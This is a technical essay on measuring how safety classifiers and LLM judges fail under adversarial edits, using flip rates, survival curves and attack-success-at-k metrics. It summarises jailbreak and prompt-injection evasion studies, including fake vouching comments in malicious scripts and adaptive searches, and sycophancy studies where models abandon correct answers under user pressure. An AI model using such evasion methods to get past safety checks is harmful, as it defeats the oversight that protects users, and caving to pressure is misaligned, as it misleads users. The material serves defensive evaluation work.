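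In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) subtract the self-flip rate from the flip rate and call the difference the excess flip rate. They edited the safety policy that a judge applies, not the text it judges, and three annotators confirmed that the edits kept the policy's meaning. GPT-5.4-mini flipped more of its verdicts than Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 7.9% against about 4.3%), but it also had a higher self-flip rate (6.8% against 0.7%). Its excess flip rate was therefore lower, at 1.1% against 3.6% for Claude Haiku. Only Claude Haiku's excess was statistically significant.

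This kind of subtraction works only if both rates are calculated by comparing verdicts in the same way. Weng and colleagues use the majority verdict of three runs as the reference for each case, but they estimate the self-flip rate by comparing single runs with each other. For a text that a judge flags in 90% of runs, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, while a single run disagrees with a majority of three 12% of the time. If they compared verdicts on the edited versions with the majority verdict, they subtracted slightly too much, which might help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had an excess of −0.8%.

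Missing verdicts can affect the flip rate more than noise does. Gemini 3 Flash often returned answers that Weng and colleagues' software couldn't read. Its excess flip rate was 7.6% without these cases and 26.6% when they counted each unreadable answer to an edited policy as a flip. The smaller gpt-oss model gave no verdict in about 20% of cases at its high reasoning setting, and She and colleagues left those results out. For a classifier in use, how to count missing verdicts depends on whether the application blocks or passes a text that gets no verdict.

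Borrowing a self-flip rate from another task is risky. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a rate of 21.2% for a judge that picked the better of two answers. The two models that wrote the answers were nearly evenly matched in published results, so the test probably contained many close calls. The paper says that judges that classify texts would need their own measurement.

### One edit or any edit in the set

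Most tests try several edits on each seed prompt, and they can report the results in two ways. The per-edit flip rate is the share of prompts whose verdict flips under one edit. This rate depends on the classifier as well as the edit. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), the same stylistic wrapper flipped 19.9% of one jailbreak judge's verdicts but 0.4% to 3.5% of other judges' verdicts. The any-edit flip rate is the share of prompts whose verdict flips under at least one edit in the set.

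If the per-edit rates for m edits are r₁ to rₘ, the any-edit rate R lies within these limits:

max(r₁, …, rₘ) ≤ R ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ.

R equals the lower limit if every prompt that flips also flips under the most effective edit, and the upper limit if no prompt flips under more than one edit. Adding an edit to the set never lowers R, because a prompt that has flipped once stays in the count.

In the first version of JevAdvBench, the observed any-edit rate for nine edit types was 29.2%, between limits of 12.1% and 55.4%. If the edits had worked independently, we would expect about 44%. The lower observed rate means that the same questions tended to flip repeatedly, presumably because JEV's verdicts on them were uncertain to begin with.

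In the later version, which uses adaptive searches, Hu and colleagues report that 46.3% of the pairs of a question and an attack method ended in a flip, and that 91.5% of the questions JEV had answered correctly flipped under at least one method. Both figures describe the same experiment, but either one alone would give a very different impression of JEV. Noise explains little of either figure, since JEV answered wrongly on only 0.17% of unchanged repeats. That rate is lower than the first version's self-flip rate of 1.0% partly because Hu and colleagues this time excluded questions that JEV got wrong in either of two preliminary runs.

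Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, use an any-edit rate without putting this in the name. Their "label flip rate" is the share of responses whose label changes under at least one paraphrase. They tested six output classifiers, in two sizes from each of three families, and sorted the responses by the original score, which here is the probability that a response is safe. These are the results for the larger model in each family:

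| Classifier | Score up to 0.25 (unsafe) | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Score from 0.75 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

Responses that a classifier had confidently labelled unsafe flipped far more often than those it had confidently labelled safe. This is worse for safety than the reverse would be, although round values like 50% and 60% suggest that the unsafe group was small. A language model wrote the paraphrases and then discarded those it judged to have changed the meaning, so some responses may have had more paraphrases left than others, and therefore more chances to flip.

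Pinneri and Louizos also give an average of 44.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B, weighting the three groups equally. If nine out of ten responses were in the safe group, the share of all responses that flipped would be below 9%. The average is fine for comparing a classifier's results on the same responses before and after training, but it isn't the chance that a typical response flips.

An any-edit rate is more relevant for an attacker who can try every edit in the set, as long as the report gives the size of the set. For the same classifier, a hundred paraphrases will produce a higher rate than ten of the same quality. Part of the increase can be noise, because a verdict can change even when the input doesn't, and more runs give more chances for that to happen. One of Ayyagari's judges flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on the Arena-Hard benchmark, and the flip rate was about 40% among the items whose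 verdict ever changed. This implies that about 12% of the items got more than one verdict over ten identical runs.

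## How many edits it takes before the verdict changes

An any-edit flip rate shows whether a verdict changed somewhere in a set of edits, but not how soon. In a chain of edits, a tester can record this as the first-flip index, the number of the edit at which a seed prompt's verdict first flips. If a classifier flags the seed and its first six edited versions and passes the seventh, the first-flip index is 7. In symbols,

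T = min { t ≥ 1 : v(xₜ) ≠ v(x₀) },

where x₀ is the seed prompt, xₜ is the version after t edits and v is the verdict. When the seeds are attacks, only those that the classifier flags unedited belong in the test.

Two related measures describe the first edited version that flips the verdict. Length at first flip is the size of that version, usually in tokens, and distance at first flip is how far it is from the seed, in the test's edit unit. If one prompt flips the verdict after 4 edits that each add 200 tokens, and another after 10 edits that each add 30, the second took more edits but the first took more added tokens (800 versus 300). The edit count matters more if the application locks out users after repeated blocks, and the length matters more if it rejects long messages. None of these measures is a guaranteed minimum, because a different series of edits might have flipped the verdict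 sooner, and only a proof can rule that out.

### Averaging only over prompts that flipped

An average first-flip index can't include prompts that never flipped, because they have no index. Suppose a tester gives two new classifiers, A and B, ten flagged seed prompts each and an edit budget of 20.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First-flip indices | 3, 5 | 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 |
| Prompts not flipped after 20 edits | 8 | 2 |
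| Flip rate | 20% | 80% |
| Mean index among flipped prompts | 4 | 12 |

A kept eight of its ten prompts blocked through all 20 edits, while B kept two. B's mean number of edits before the verdict changed is three times A's, but the mean leaves out the prompts that stayed blocked, which are each classifier's best results.

The mean also depends on when the tester stops, so it can change even if the classifier doesn't. With a budget of 10 edits, only three of B's prompts would have flipped, at edits 5, 7 and 9, and B's mean would have been 7 instead of 12. With a budget of 100, A might have had some late flips that raised its mean well above 4.

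*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) provides real figures from a related problem. The study tested nine general language models by pressing each one, over up to eight rounds, to abandon a correct answer. In 88 of the 140 conversations set aside for checking the study's predictions, the model switched from its correct answer, at round 5.7 on average. In the other 52, it was still correct after round 8. Counting each of those 52 as 8 raises the average to about 6.6, which still underestimates how long the models would have stayed correct because testing stopped after round 8.

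### Censored prompts and the survival curve

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, in which "survival" can mean going without any event, including a flip. A prompt that has not flipped when the edit budget runs out is censored, meaning we know only that its first-flip index exceeds the budget. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) names the two usual causes of censoring: the study ends before the event, or a subject withdraws.

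*OSCAR* (2026) describes a robot that meets an obstacle in a corridor and waits for it to clear. If the robot gives up after 40 seconds and takes another route, the observation shows only that the obstacle lasts longer than 40 seconds. Discarding that observation would make obstacles seem to clear sooner than they do. *OSCAR* keeps it in the calculation up to the 40th second, then removes it without counting it as a clearance.

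The standard way to do this is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For each edit k, let nₖ be the number of prompts that are still under test and unflipped just before that edit, and let dₖ be the number that flip at it. The fraction dₖ/nₖ estimates the hazard, the chance that a prompt flips at this edit if it has survived all the earlier ones. The estimated share of prompts that survive past edit t is the product

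S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ).

For classifier B, S stays at 1 until edit 5, when one of the ten prompts flips and S falls to 0.9. At edit 7, one of the remaining nine flips, so S becomes 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. Repeating this calculation for each later flip gives a curve that goes down in steps.

| After edit | A: share not yet flipped | B: share not yet flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
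| 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 90% |
| 7 | 80% | 80% |
| 9 | 80% | 70% |
| 13 | 80% | 50% |
| 19 | 80% | 20% |
| 20 | 80% | 20% |

Here the formula gives the same result as simple counting, because every unflipped prompt received all 20 edits. It becomes useful when some prompts drop out before flipping or receiving all their edits. Suppose one of ten prompts flips at edit 5, a technical fault ends testing on two others after edit 6, and another prompt flips at edit 8. Seven prompts are still being tested just before edit 8, so S(8) = 0.9 × 6/7, or 77%. Counting the two lost prompts as survivors would give 80%, and excluding them would give 75%.

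The median first-flip index is the first edit at which the curve reaches 50% or lower. B's median is 13. A's curve never falls that far, so its median is "not reached", or "over 20". Li, Krishnan and Padman write such results with a plus sign, as in "8.0+" for a test of eight rounds. This notation is accurate, but two classifiers that both lose fewer than half of their prompts can't be ranked by their medians.

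The restricted mean avoids this problem by averaging over all prompts, with the budget entered for each one that did not flip:

- A: (3 + 5 + 8 × 20) / 10 = 16.8
- B: (5 + 7 + 9 + 11 + 13 + 15 + 17 + 19 + 2 × 20) / 10 = 13.6

The area under the survival curve from 0 to 20 is the average number of the first 20 edits that a prompt lasts. Classifier A now comes out ahead, as it should with a flip rate of 20%. The budget, here 20 edits, is part of the measure and has to be the same for both classifiers.

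*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies these tools to attacks on AI agents. It counts how many separate attack plans a simulated attacker tries before one succeeds, up to a limit of ten. The event it measures is a completed harmful task rather than a changed verdict, but the same calculations work for both. The paper plots the share of attacks that have succeeded so far, instead of the share that haven't, and adds up the curve's values to get the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD). For our classifiers, RMJD would be 3.4 for A and 7.2 for B, where higher is worse. The paper recommends it for comparing systems that end up with similar attack success rates but differ in how soon the attacks succeed.

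No single number describes the whole curve, however. After five edits, the verdict has changed on two prompts for A and only one for B. With a budget of 5, the restricted means would be 4.8 for A and 5.0 for B, which reverses the ranking. An operator who suspends an account after five blocked messages might reasonably prefer B, because an attacker would get only a few tries.

Ten prompts are also far too few for a precise estimate. Talokar and colleagues compute 95% confidence intervals with Greenwood's formula, which estimates the curve's variance from the same counts of flips and remaining prompts. In our example, the formula and the transformation they use give intervals of 41% to 95% for A's survival after 20 edits and 3% to 47% for B's. The intervals overlap slightly, even though B lost four times as many prompts as A.

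### When the survival curve goes wrong

The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that prompts which leave the test early would have flipped at the same rate as those that stayed. This holds when prompts drop out because of random server faults. If a tester gives up on prompts that look hopeless, the remaining prompts are easier to flip and the curve falls too fast. *OSCAR*'s robot would have the same problem if it gave up sooner on obstacles that looked permanent.

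A different error arises when an edit removes the malicious instruction, because a verdict of "benign" is then correct. *FIGS* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether language models cave in to users, noting that a test that counts every change of position as a flip doesn't show whether a model would change its position for good reasons. When testing a classifier, the tester could stop the series once the attack's meaning is lost and mark the prompt as censored. But it is wrong to assume that such a prompt would have flipped at the usual rate, because it can never become a successful attack.

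Losing its malicious meaning is what statisticians call a competing risk for a prompt, because it rules out a successful attack. Suppose four of ten prompts lose their malicious meaning at edit 5, and three of the remaining six flip the classifier's verdict at edit 10. Treating the four as censored gives an estimated flip rate of 3/6, or 50%, but only 3 of the 10 attacks, or 30%, got through with their meaning intact. The 50% would be right only for a hypothetical attacker whose edits never destroy that meaning. The direct solution is to report, at each edit, the share of prompts that have flipped with their meaning intact, the share that have lost it, and the share still blocked.

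Reducing ordinary censoring doesn't remove the Kaplan–Meier overestimate caused by competing risks. In the simulations of *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (2026), the total overestimate at five years was about 0.207 with no ordinary censoring and 0.209 with a great deal of it, while the spread between simulated datasets grew about 4.5-fold. Reducing ordinary censoring with a larger edit budget may therefore make the curve more precise without reducing its bias.

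Random changes of verdict also accumulate over a long series. Suppose a classifier flags a text in 95% of runs and passes it in 5%. If a tester sends that text 20 times unchanged, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The median first-flip index would be 14, even though the text never changed. A tester can guard against this by sending each seed unchanged as many times as there are edits and drawing a second curve from the results. Alternatively, the tester can count a flip only if it happens again when they resend the same version.

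A single success probability can replace the curve only if it stays the same across attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1/p, so a classifier that fails on 2% of attempts should last 50 on average. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) studies how many times a language model must answer the same prompt before it produces something unsafe. It notes that standard estimators become invalid when an attacker keeps revising the prompt, because the probability then changes from one attempt to the next. The Kaplan–Meier curve allows for this change by estimating a separate hazard at every edit. But it describes one classifier under one way of choosing edits, and a better search would produce a steeper curve.

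Hazard ratios rest on a stronger assumption. A hazard ratio of 2 between two classifiers means that one's verdicts flip at twice the rate of the other's, and the usual model, Cox proportional hazards, assumes that this ratio is the same at every edit. That assumption fails for A and B, because their curves cross. Li, Krishnan and Padman found that it also failed for one of their main predictors, how abruptly the wording changed from one prompt to the next. Talokar and colleagues report hazard ratios for attacks in different languages, which are best read as averages over the ten plans unless a check shows that they stay constant.

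Conversation length may explain another result in the same study by Li, Krishnan and Padman. They report that cumulative change in wording protects a conversation, and suggest that models adapt to gradual shifts. But if the total stops at the failure, conversations that last longer will automatically have higher totals. Elsewhere they describe the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative change as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, which suggests the opposite. A tester who relates the first-flip index to the total distance travelled would have the same problem.

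Confidence intervals also assume that seed prompts are independent. Talokar and colleagues use 176 prompts, made up of four variants of each of 44 harmful tasks. If one variant of a task gets through early, the others are likely to as well, so an interval that treats all 176 as independent observations will be too narrow. Test sets for classifiers often contain near-duplicates too, so a tester should group related seeds and resample whole groups when estimating uncertainty.

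### Nine classifiers under step-by-step lengthening

A study from September 2026 applies first-flip measures to safety classifiers by making malicious prompts longer step by step. Flip Rate is the share of prompts whose verdict changes from malicious to benign, Flip Round is the step at which this first happens, and Flip Length is the length of the text at that point. The study tested nine small classifiers on 100 prompts. Five classifiers flipped on some prompts, with flip rates from 8% to 92% and first flips at roughly 2,600 to 9,400 tokens.

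Four classifiers had no flips, so every prompt they flagged was censored. They withstood this kind of lengthening up to the limit of the test, but they might not withstand longer texts or other edits.

Two of the five were Prompt Guard models. One had a flip rate of 15% and an average flip round of 45.7, and the other had a flip rate of 92% and an average flip round of 61.1. The first is much more robust by flip rate, but the second is more robust by flip round. These published results show the same reversal as the invented example, for the same reason. The average flip round includes only prompts that flipped, so it describes 15% of the prompts for one model and 92% for the other.

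The restricted mean can settle the matter, provided that we know the budget. If both models had the same budget of M steps, and the percentages refer to all prompts under test, the restricted means are

- 0.15 × 45.7 + 0.85 × M for the first model, and
- 0.92 × 61.1 + 0.08 × M for the second.

With M = 100, this gives about 92 and 64 steps. The first model is more robust for any budget above 64 steps. The budget can't have been much lower, because an average flip round of 61.1 requires at least one flip at step 62 or later. So the model with the lower average flip round was almost certainly the more robust one in this test.

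A stated maximum length can be checked the same way. If some prompts first flipped at about 9,400 tokens, the test must have included texts at least that long, so a lower stated maximum would be a mistake or would refer to something else. A maximum in tokens also stops short and long prompts after different numbers of rounds. The unflipped prompts are then censored at different rounds, so using one M for all of them, as above, is only an approximation.

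The study is inconsistent about which models flipped, and it gives both 92 and 100 as the number of prompts flagged before any lengthening. Its count of 71 flips also doesn't match its flip rate of 92%, since 71 is 77% of 92 and 71% of 100. The counts may come from different runs or different selections of prompts.

These disagreements matter to anyone quoting the 92%, but less for comparing the two Prompt Guard models. Even with a flip rate of 71% and a budget of 100 steps, the second model's restricted mean would be about 72 steps, still well below 92. The study also tested whether the lengthened texts still worked on a language model, which no first-flip measure can show.

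### Verdicts that flip and later return

The first-flip index ignores everything after the first flip. This is appropriate when the attacker sees each verdict and stops at the first pass. But a verdict can flip at edit 7 and return to "malicious" at edit 12. Such a response is non-monotone, meaning that more edits don't always help the attacker. An attacker who can't see the verdicts and submits only the twelfth version would fail.

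Testing only some of the versions is also risky because a verdict can flip and then return. A tester who checks after edits 0, 5, 15 and 20 would miss the flip at edit 7 and record the prompt as censored at 20. If a check does find a flip, the tester knows only that the verdict changed after the previous check. Statisticians call this interval censoring, and the report should give the interval instead of using the tested edit as the first-flip index.

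Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, has a simple way to record returns to an earlier position. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) had users press 17 models over five turns. They measured Turn of Flip, the average turn at which a model first leaves its expected position, and Number of Flip, the number of times it changes sides, which can be at most four in five turns.

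In debates where the user only kept disagreeing, the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model had a Turn of Flip of 0.83 and changed sides 2.63 times on average, so it typically switched almost at once and then switched back. OpenAI's o3-mini had a Turn of Flip of 4.97 and changed sides only 0.01 times on average. The definition of Turn of Flip gives no value for a dialogue without a flip, but o3-mini's average could hardly be so close to 5 unless such dialogues counted as 5. Turn of Flip would then be a restricted mean with a budget of five turns.

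Cloudflare's figures on language models that audit code suggest a similar pattern on a larger scale, though with group rates instead of individual series. For Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), its researchers took 100 scripts that they had confirmed as malicious or abusive and inserted comments falsely vouching for the code. Seven unnamed models then judged the scripts. These are the shares that four of them flagged, with the average for all seven:

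| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-frontier model 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier model 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier model 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Frontier model 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Average of all seven | 68% | 67% | 75% |

The first model's detection rate fell by 23 points and then recovered by 5. Cloudflare attributes such recoveries to the number of comments, which made the scripts look suspicious. For the second model, the comments raised the detection rate from the start. A test that used only 1,000 comments would have understated the first model's weakness, and the average over all models would have hidden it.

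These rates don't prove that any single script went from flagged to passed and back to flagged. The first model passed about ten scripts with no comments added, and the five-point recovery could come entirely from some of those scripts being flagged for the first time at 1,000 comments. Cloudflare would have to publish the series of verdicts for each script to settle this.

Cloudflare also grouped the results by how much of each file the comments took up, and the reversal looks much stronger in these figures. The models flagged 67.3% of scripts without comments, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, 77.0% at 1% to 10%, and about 98% or more above 25%. But these groups contain different scripts. Huge files end up in the group below 1% because 20 comments are a tiny share of their content, and the models caught only 17.6% of files over 3 megabytes even without comments. Adding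 20 comments lowered detection of those files by 5.4 points and raised it by 4.9 points for files under 100 kilobytes. File size therefore probably explains much of the dip. To show that detection falls and then rises, a tester should test the same seeds at every number of edits.

A survival curve shows the share of prompts that have stayed flagged through every edit so far, so it can't show when a prompt that flipped to unflagged is flagged again. Plotting the share flagged after each edit alongside the curve reveals these reversals. If 40% of prompts have never flipped by edit 20 but 70% are flagged at that point, at least 30% have flipped and then been flagged again.

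### Score margins along the way

If the classifier returns a score, the tester can also record the margin, which is the score minus the threshold. A positive margin means "malicious" for a classifier that flags high scores. The following invented margins belong to three prompts with the same score at the start:

| After edit | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
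| 5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

If these are the only versions tested, prompts 1 and 2 are both censored at 20 and count the same in the survival curve. Their margins show that the edits barely affected prompt 1 but brought prompt 2 close to flipping. Prompt 3 is the only one whose verdict flipped, but it had almost recovered by the end.

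In the September 2026 study, the margins of the classifiers that flipped shrank steadily as the texts grew, as they did for prompt 2. This steady decline suggests that many of the unflipped prompts would have flipped if more edits had been allowed. Predicting exactly when is difficult because the decline may level off, and in Cloudflare's test more of the same edit sometimes raised detection. Reporting the last margin of each unflipped prompt is safer than using it to extrapolate the edit at which the verdict would first change.

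Equal changes in score can differ in importance. A drop from 0.99 to 0.95 and a drop from 0.60 to 0.56 both reduce the margin by 0.04. But if we read the scores as probabilities, the first drop cuts the odds of "malicious" from 99 to 1 to 19 to 1, while the second cuts them only from 1.5 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. Large changes in the odds can therefore look small when scores are close to 0 or 1, and plotting the logarithm of the odds makes them easier to see. Margins from two classifiers aren't directly comparable, since their scores may be scaled differently.

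The starting margin also helps to explain which verdicts flip. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gave eleven language models the same conversation with and without a line of pushback and compared their answers. Pushback had several times more effect when a model had been close to undecided. But for the most affected models, questions they had answered with certainty still accounted for about half of the total effect. Classifiers may behave similarly, since confident "unsafe" labels also flipped in Pinneri and Louizos's paraphrase test. If they do, a tester can't assume that high-scoring prompts will keep their verdicts and edit only the borderline ones.

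Scores can also change without any edit, as JEV's severity score did, so an edit may not be the cause of a drop in the margin from 0.45 to 0.42. The tester can check by scoring the same version several times.

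## Attempts, queries and computing effort

An attack with a first-flip index of 3 may have been easy or hard, because finding those three edits may have taken one try or a thousand. Suppose an attacker downloads a classifier, tries 400 versions of a message on the private copy, and sends the application only the version that passed, which differs from the seed by three words. Testers could correctly record this as three edits, one attempt on the application, or 401 classifier calls, counting the 400 on the private copy.

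| Budget | What it counts | In the example | What a defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | Changes between the seed and the final text | 3 words | Cap the length of messages |
| Attempts | Texts sent to the real application | 1 | Limit or suspend accounts |
| Calls | Texts given to the classifier, including private copies | 401 | Limit them, if nobody else can run the classifier |
| Computation | Operations in all the models involved | 401 classifier runs, plus the writing of the versions | Make each attack more expensive |

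An application can count attempts, but an attacker gets a new allowance with each account. It can't count edits because it never receives the seed prompt. The operator also can't control how many calls an attacker makes to Prompt Guard 2, which anyone may apply to download, or to JEV, which anyone can buy access to.

A defender can also judge each attempt partly by the sender's earlier ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an open-source detector that keeps a running record of how close each sender's texts come to the threshold. In a single test, ten texts that scored just below the threshold led the detector to block a later text from the same sender, even though the later text scored lower. The test checked that the software works as designed. It didn't measure how many attackers the method would stop or how many ordinary users with borderline messages it would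 block.

### Success within k attempts

Attack success rate (ASR) at k is the share of attack goals that an attacker achieves within k attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The formula works for a tester who draws edited versions at random from the same source, but not for Munirathinam's detector, where earlier attempts make later ones harder, or for an attacker who learns from each failure.

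In practice p is unknown. If a tester makes n trials on a seed and c of them succeed, the obvious estimate puts c/n in place of p. This comes out too low on average, because (1 − p)ᵏ is a curved function of p and the errors above and below the true value don't cancel. An unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 20 trials and k = 5, it is 8,568/15,504, so the estimate is 44.7%. Using c/n would give 41.0%. The unbiased formula needs at least k trials, so 20 trials on a seed can't give its ASR at 100.

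### Why the average success rate is not enough

Seeds differ in how easily they flip, and ASR at k depends heavily on these differences. In each of the following invented cases, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average:

| Success rates of the seeds | ASR at 1 | ASR at 10 | ASR at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every seed has p = 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% of seeds have p = 0.1, the rest 0 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
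| 1% of seeds have p = 1, the rest 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Putting the average p into the formula always gives the top row, the highest ASR at k that this average allows. The tester should therefore estimate ASR at k for each seed and then average the estimates. If one of ten seeds succeeds in all 20 of its trials and the others never succeed, averaging over seeds gives the correct ASR at 5, which is 10%. Pooling the 200 trials and applying the same formula gives 41%.

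This also limits the protection that a guarantee about average errors can offer. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) choose a judge's instructions so that its miss rate stays below an operator-set limit with high probability. The guarantee covers attacks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If the miss rate is 5%, an attacker with 100 attempts could succeed on as few as 5% of goals or as many as 99%, depending on how the misses are spread across goals.

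The seeds with success rates close to zero determine how quickly ASR rises at large k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves this for language models that get repeated tries at benchmark problems. The negative logarithm of the overall success rate shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ if and only if the density of single-attempt success rates p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Suppose 100 attempts succeed on 90% of seeds. Reaching 95% would take about 130 attempts if every seed had the same p, but about 400 under the power law with b = 0.5.

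Those hard seeds are also the most difficult to measure. A seed with p = 0.01 has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 20 trials, in which case it looks the same as a seed that never flips. To measure results at 100 attempts, a tester has to make at least 100 attempts on each seed rather than extrapolate from 20.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the values of k before the test and reporting the whole sequence, since a tester who chooses afterwards can pick the value that gives the most favorable result. It also warns that near-duplicates, independently drawn versions and adaptive attacks produce different curves. A curve of ASR against k therefore applies only to the classifier and the source of edits used in the test.

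### Spurious flips over many calls

The same formula applies to verdicts that change without any edit, and it gave the 64% chance of a pass in 20 unedited calls in the earlier example. A tester who compares a 20-call search with a single unedited call would subtract only 5 points and attribute the remaining 59 to the edits, although they are all noise. The unedited control therefore needs as many calls as the search.

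Another precaution is to retest the winning version. After their search finished, Hu and colleagues froze each edited question, sent it to JEV three more times, and counted a success only if at least two answers were wrong, so a chance error during the search was not enough. If noise alone produced a wrong answer in 5% of calls, an ineffective edit would pass this check only 0.7% of the time. JEV's actual noise rate was 0.17%.

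The two-out-of-three rule understates what a persistent attacker can do. If an edited text passes in 30% of runs, it meets the rule only 22% of the time, but an attacker who sends it three times has a 66% chance of getting it through at least once. It is best to report the share of repeats that passed, because readers can calculate both figures from it.

### Fixed lists and searches that use feedback

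With a fixed list of edits, the order of the edits doesn't affect how many seeds flip. In a search that uses feedback, the chance of success can change at every step, so the formula for independent attempts doesn't apply. The tester has to run the search to its full budget to know the success rate at that budget.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported a small search of this type. For each system, they took the 50 blocked requests closest to its threshold. The search added phrases one at a time from a pool of nine and kept those that moved the judge towards a pass. It used at most eight queries per request, and succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against JEV and 11 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra.

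Li and colleagues concede that this gap could be due to chance. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 3% to 22% for JEV and 12% to 36% for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison also favours JEV because most of the phrases came from attacks that already worked on language-model judges. Each system had its own 50 closest requests, so the two searches may have started from different texts.

Noise could also explain some of the successes. By the earlier estimate, a flagged request re-sent unedited has an almost 5% chance of passing GPT-6 Astra and a 0.6% chance of passing JEV. If these chances were the same for every request, eight unedited calls would get about a third of the requests past GPT-6 Astra, more than the search did, and about 5% past JEV, half as many as the search did. The noise for GPT-6 Astra is probably concentrated in fewer requests, or includes many changes between "block" and "review".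 Li and colleagues re-sent each clean request only twice, so there is no eight-call control to show how many of the successes came from noise.

Hiding the probabilities made little difference to how often the search succeeded. When it saw only the resulting action, it succeeded on 4 of 50 requests against JEV and 14 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra. Successful searches against JEV took a median of six queries without the probabilities and four with them. A search limited to nine phrases and eight queries left little room for the probabilities to help, so this result shouldn't reassure operators who reveal scores.

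This search was clearly weak, because it got only 22% of blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra even though its pool included a sentence that had got 56% through on its own. A version that took all of the judge's answers into account did no better, with 10 of 50. The cause isn't clear, but phrases that the search had already added may have weakened the sentence. In a separate experiment on GLM-5.3, half of that sentence got 53% of blocked requests through, while the full sentence got only 26% through.

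A failed search gives only an upper bound on robustness. If a search flips 11 of 50 verdicts, at most 39 can withstand every sequence of edits that the search's rules allow, and a better search might reduce that number. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. Most of the success rates were above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero.

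Munirathinam found the same weakness in his own prompt-injection detectors. One, which compares a text with known attacks and allows for synonyms, caught 19 of 20 attacks at first but none after an attacker who knew its scoring rules adapted them. Another's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, though the full set of detectors together still caught all 20 texts that had defeated it. This last result is weaker than it looks, because the full set was tested on a fixed list of texts adapted only to that one detector.

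### Risk-compute curves

The same number of calls can also take very different amounts of time. Li and colleagues' search took about 200 seconds and $0.05 against JEV, and about 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra, mainly because JEV responds much faster. The work between calls varies even more, since one attacker may paste in a ready-made phrase while another runs a large model to write each new version.

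*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares different attacks by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications inside a model. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.6 trillion FLOPs (1.6 TFLOPs) to process 100 tokens.

The study ran three attacks on ten language models, allowing up to ten steps per harmful request. A template attack wrapped the request in a randomly chosen ready-made text. A rewriting attack had another language model revise the request after each refusal. The gradient attack was GCG, the search for optimised strings mentioned earlier, which evaluates 128 candidate strings at every step. Equal step counts therefore don't mean equal computing effort, because a GCG step runs the target model more than a hundred times and a template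 step runs it once.

A risk-compute curve plots an attack's success rate against the computation it uses. Each point represents a step limit from 1 to 10. Its horizontal position is the average number of FLOPs spent per request up to that limit, and its vertical position is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by then. An attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so requests that take few steps add little to the average.

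Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve with two metrics:

- Compute to 50% risk is the average computation per request at the first step limit where the attack has succeeded on at least half of the requests. If it never gets that far, the value is infinite. This works like the median first-flip index and has the same drawback, because it can't rank two models that both stay below 50%.
- Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the total computation. As defined, this is an average success rate with no unit. The published values are in risk per TFLOP, so the calculation must have included a further division by computation.

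These are some of the results on HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests:

| Model | Success within ten steps: GCG | Success within ten steps: templates | TFLOPs to 50% risk: GCG | TFLOPs to 50% risk: templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 94% | 399.7 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 86% | Not reached | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 67% | 83% | 189.0 | 24.5 |
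| Tulu 3 8B, early training stage | 31% | 50% | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 54% | 90% | 503.6 | 25.7 |

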